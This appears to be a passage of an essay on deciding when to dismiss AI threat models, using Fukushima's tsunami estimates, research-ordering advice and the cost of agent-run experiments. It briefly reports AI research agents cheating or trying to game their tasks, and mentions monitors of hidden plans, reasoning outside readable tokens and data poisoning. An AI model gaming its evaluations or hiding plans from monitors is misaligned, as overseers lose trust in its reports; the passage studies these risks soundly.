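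A 2006 trial calculation put the frequency of a tsunami above 10 metres at between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year. TEPCO did not treat this as a real frequency, but it would probably still have been too high to exclude the hazard under the American standard, because flooding at that level was very likely to damage a core. Geologists had reported in 2001 that large tsunamis might hit the coast every 800 to 1,100 years, although TEPCO's model of the tsunami of the year 869 stayed just below 10 metres.

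After the 2008 results, TEPCO and other operators asked the Society of Civil Engineers to review the society's method, with a new version expected in 2013. TEPCO took no extra precautions in the meantime. The National Research Council found this lack of urgency puzzling, because TEPCO could have raised the emergency generators and batteries or sealed the entrances without rebuilding the harbour. These measures might not have prevented the accident, but they could have reduced the damage. In the decision rule, r is zero if the findings arrive after the disaster, so a slow study may need interim precautions.

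The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake, had an even lower original tsunami estimate of 2 to 3 metres, but its operator had built it 14.8 metres above sea level. The tsunami there reached about 13 metres, and all three reactors shut down safely. The original estimates for Onagawa and Fukushima were both too low by a factor of at least four, but Onagawa stood at about five times its estimated tsunami height and Fukushima at about three times.

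### Which step to do first

Researchers can apply the same reasoning to the order of steps within a project. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Jacob Steinhardt advises doing first whatever is most likely to kill a project per hour spent. Steinhardt made little research progress for over a year before adopting this approach, and afterwards finished a project every four months on average, though other changes also helped. If failure is equally likely at any moment during a task, then

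Failure rate = ln(1 ÷ chance of success) ÷ time

Suppose one task takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, while another takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. Their failure rates are 0.009 and 0.22 per hour, respectively, so the researcher should start with the two-hour task. If it fails, the researcher can skip the 12-hour task.

A quick bound usually does well in this comparison. A one-hour calculation with a 30% chance of ending the project has a rate of 0.36 per hour, while a 40-hour pilot with a 50% chance of ending it has a rate of 0.017. Steinhardt also recommends bounds that come from experiments. A researcher can replace a difficult part of a system with a version that has an unfair advantage, such as access to the right answers. If the system still fails, improving that part won't make it work.

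For example, someone might propose a tool that reads a model's hidden plans and passes them to a monitor. Before building it, they could test the monitor on accurate written descriptions of plans. If the monitor missed the dangerous ones, the tool would not help without a better monitor.

Steinhardt doesn't consider pessimism or one failed experiment enough to rule out an idea, since the experiment may have tested only 0.1% of the ways to carry it out. The ordering accounts only for the researchers' time, not for the harm that a false dismissal could cause.

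Quick dismissal makes most sense when there are many more ideas than researchers. Suppose five researchers have 50 ideas, and each study takes one person three months. Studying all of them would take two and a half years. If the researchers first spend half a day on a bound for each idea, they finish the bounds in a week. If that leaves ten ideas, they can study those in six months. If 2% of dismissals are wrong, they should expect 0.8 mistakes among the 40 ideas they dismissed. But if they dismiss nothing, a real threat might wait more than two years to be studied.

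### When an experiment is as cheap as an estimate

That argument assumes that studies take months, but in 2026 AI agents made some experiments much cheaper. Raffel (2026), in *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, mentions that a Google model was running experiments from a basic description while Raffel wrote the post. In *AlphaLab*, a typical campaign had 50 experiments. The agents cost $3 to $4 per experiment, and the chips would add $100 to $600 per campaign, for a total of about $5 to $16 per experiment. An afternoon of a researcher's time costs about $600, which would pay for at least 37 of these experiments.

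Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine AI agents that worked on training a strong model with only a weaker model's guidance. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance lost by using the weaker teacher. The agents recovered 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. Anthropic suggests that many cheap trials might make up for poor judgment about which ideas are promising, and might succeed where experienced researchers would have given up. If so, there is less reason to dismiss a research direction because of a quick estimate.

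Chen and colleagues had agents look for training methods to reduce ten problems in small models, including deception and flattery. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. On the seven problems for which human researchers also submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long would cost around $130, at about $4 an hour each, plus the cost of the chips. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

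The final experiment can be a small part of the total cost. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) reports spending $539 on agents for one final search and about $4,500 on the exploratory runs before it. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a ten-week project that used about 2,400 chip-hours and one to two hours of human oversight a day while active. It does not claim that the agent was cheaper than a person.

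Agents also make mistakes. In *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), they passed only 51 of 180 scientific research trials. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 72% of its trials at about $15 per success. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Anthropic's agents also tried to game their task, and the agents' best method gave no statistically significant improvement on a production model.

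An experiment that misses a real pathway can lead to a false dismissal. If an agent would find a real pathway only half the time, a negative result lowers the probability that the pathway exists from 1% to about 0.5%. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) add in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that agents may make errors that human reviewers are unlikely to catch, and that copies of the same model may make the same errors. If so, using one AI model to test 50 threat models could produce many false dismissals at once.

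Small experiments also need something to measure. Anthropic's technical report notes that its task had a clear score, unlike most alignment research. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the main difficulty is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which of them matter. Small experiments can't answer some questions, such as those about computing power that Epoch AI's researchers want to settle with large experiments. They work better for questions about poisoned data or fine-tuning, where a quick estimate is still useful because it gives a prediction the experiment can test.

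### Recording a dismissal

A dismissal can become wrong without anyone noticing, because the people who relied on it have moved on to other work. A useful record therefore includes the threat model, the route, the estimates of requirement and supply, the assumptions behind them, and the specific changes that would reopen the question. The table gives examples.

| Dismissal | Assumption that could change | Reopen if |
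|---|---|---|
| 1,000 stolen H100s can't train a frontier model in a year | The chips' speed and the compute required | A thief could get chips twice as fast, or a developer matches the frontier with half the assumed compute |
| A model has to write down any long plan | Little computation happens between readable tokens | A developer loops layers, passes internal states between tokens or doubles the depth |
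| Poisoned advertisements can't reach the training data | Web crawlers leave out the content of ads | Developers start training on screenshots of web pages |
| A model's time horizon is too short for it to be dangerous | The tests give a reliable upper limit | The upper limit passes 20 hours, or the model solves the hardest tasks |

A review date catches gradual changes that no single event would reveal. The stolen-H100 dismissal had a margin of about a factor of eight under a cautious requirement. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, that margin falls to 2.7 after one year and disappears in just under two, so an annual review would catch the change in time.

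Recording assumptions in a consistent form also makes it easier to find dismissals that rely on the same assumption. If 12 of 50 dismissals depend on the speed of the same chip, all 12 should be reconsidered once a faster chip exists. The record of a failed experiment should include why the method failed, since Steinhardt finds negative results of little use without an explanation.

Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the record. Japan's nuclear regulator knew about TEPCO's revised tsunami estimates but never formally reviewed them. A written rule to reopen the question if any serious model predicted a wave above 10 metres would have applied in 2008, and it could have required temporary protection until the study was finished. Outsiders often can't see whether an AI developer has changed a model's architecture, so a dismissal that depends on the architecture should lapse at its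 review date unless the developer confirms that the assumption still holds.
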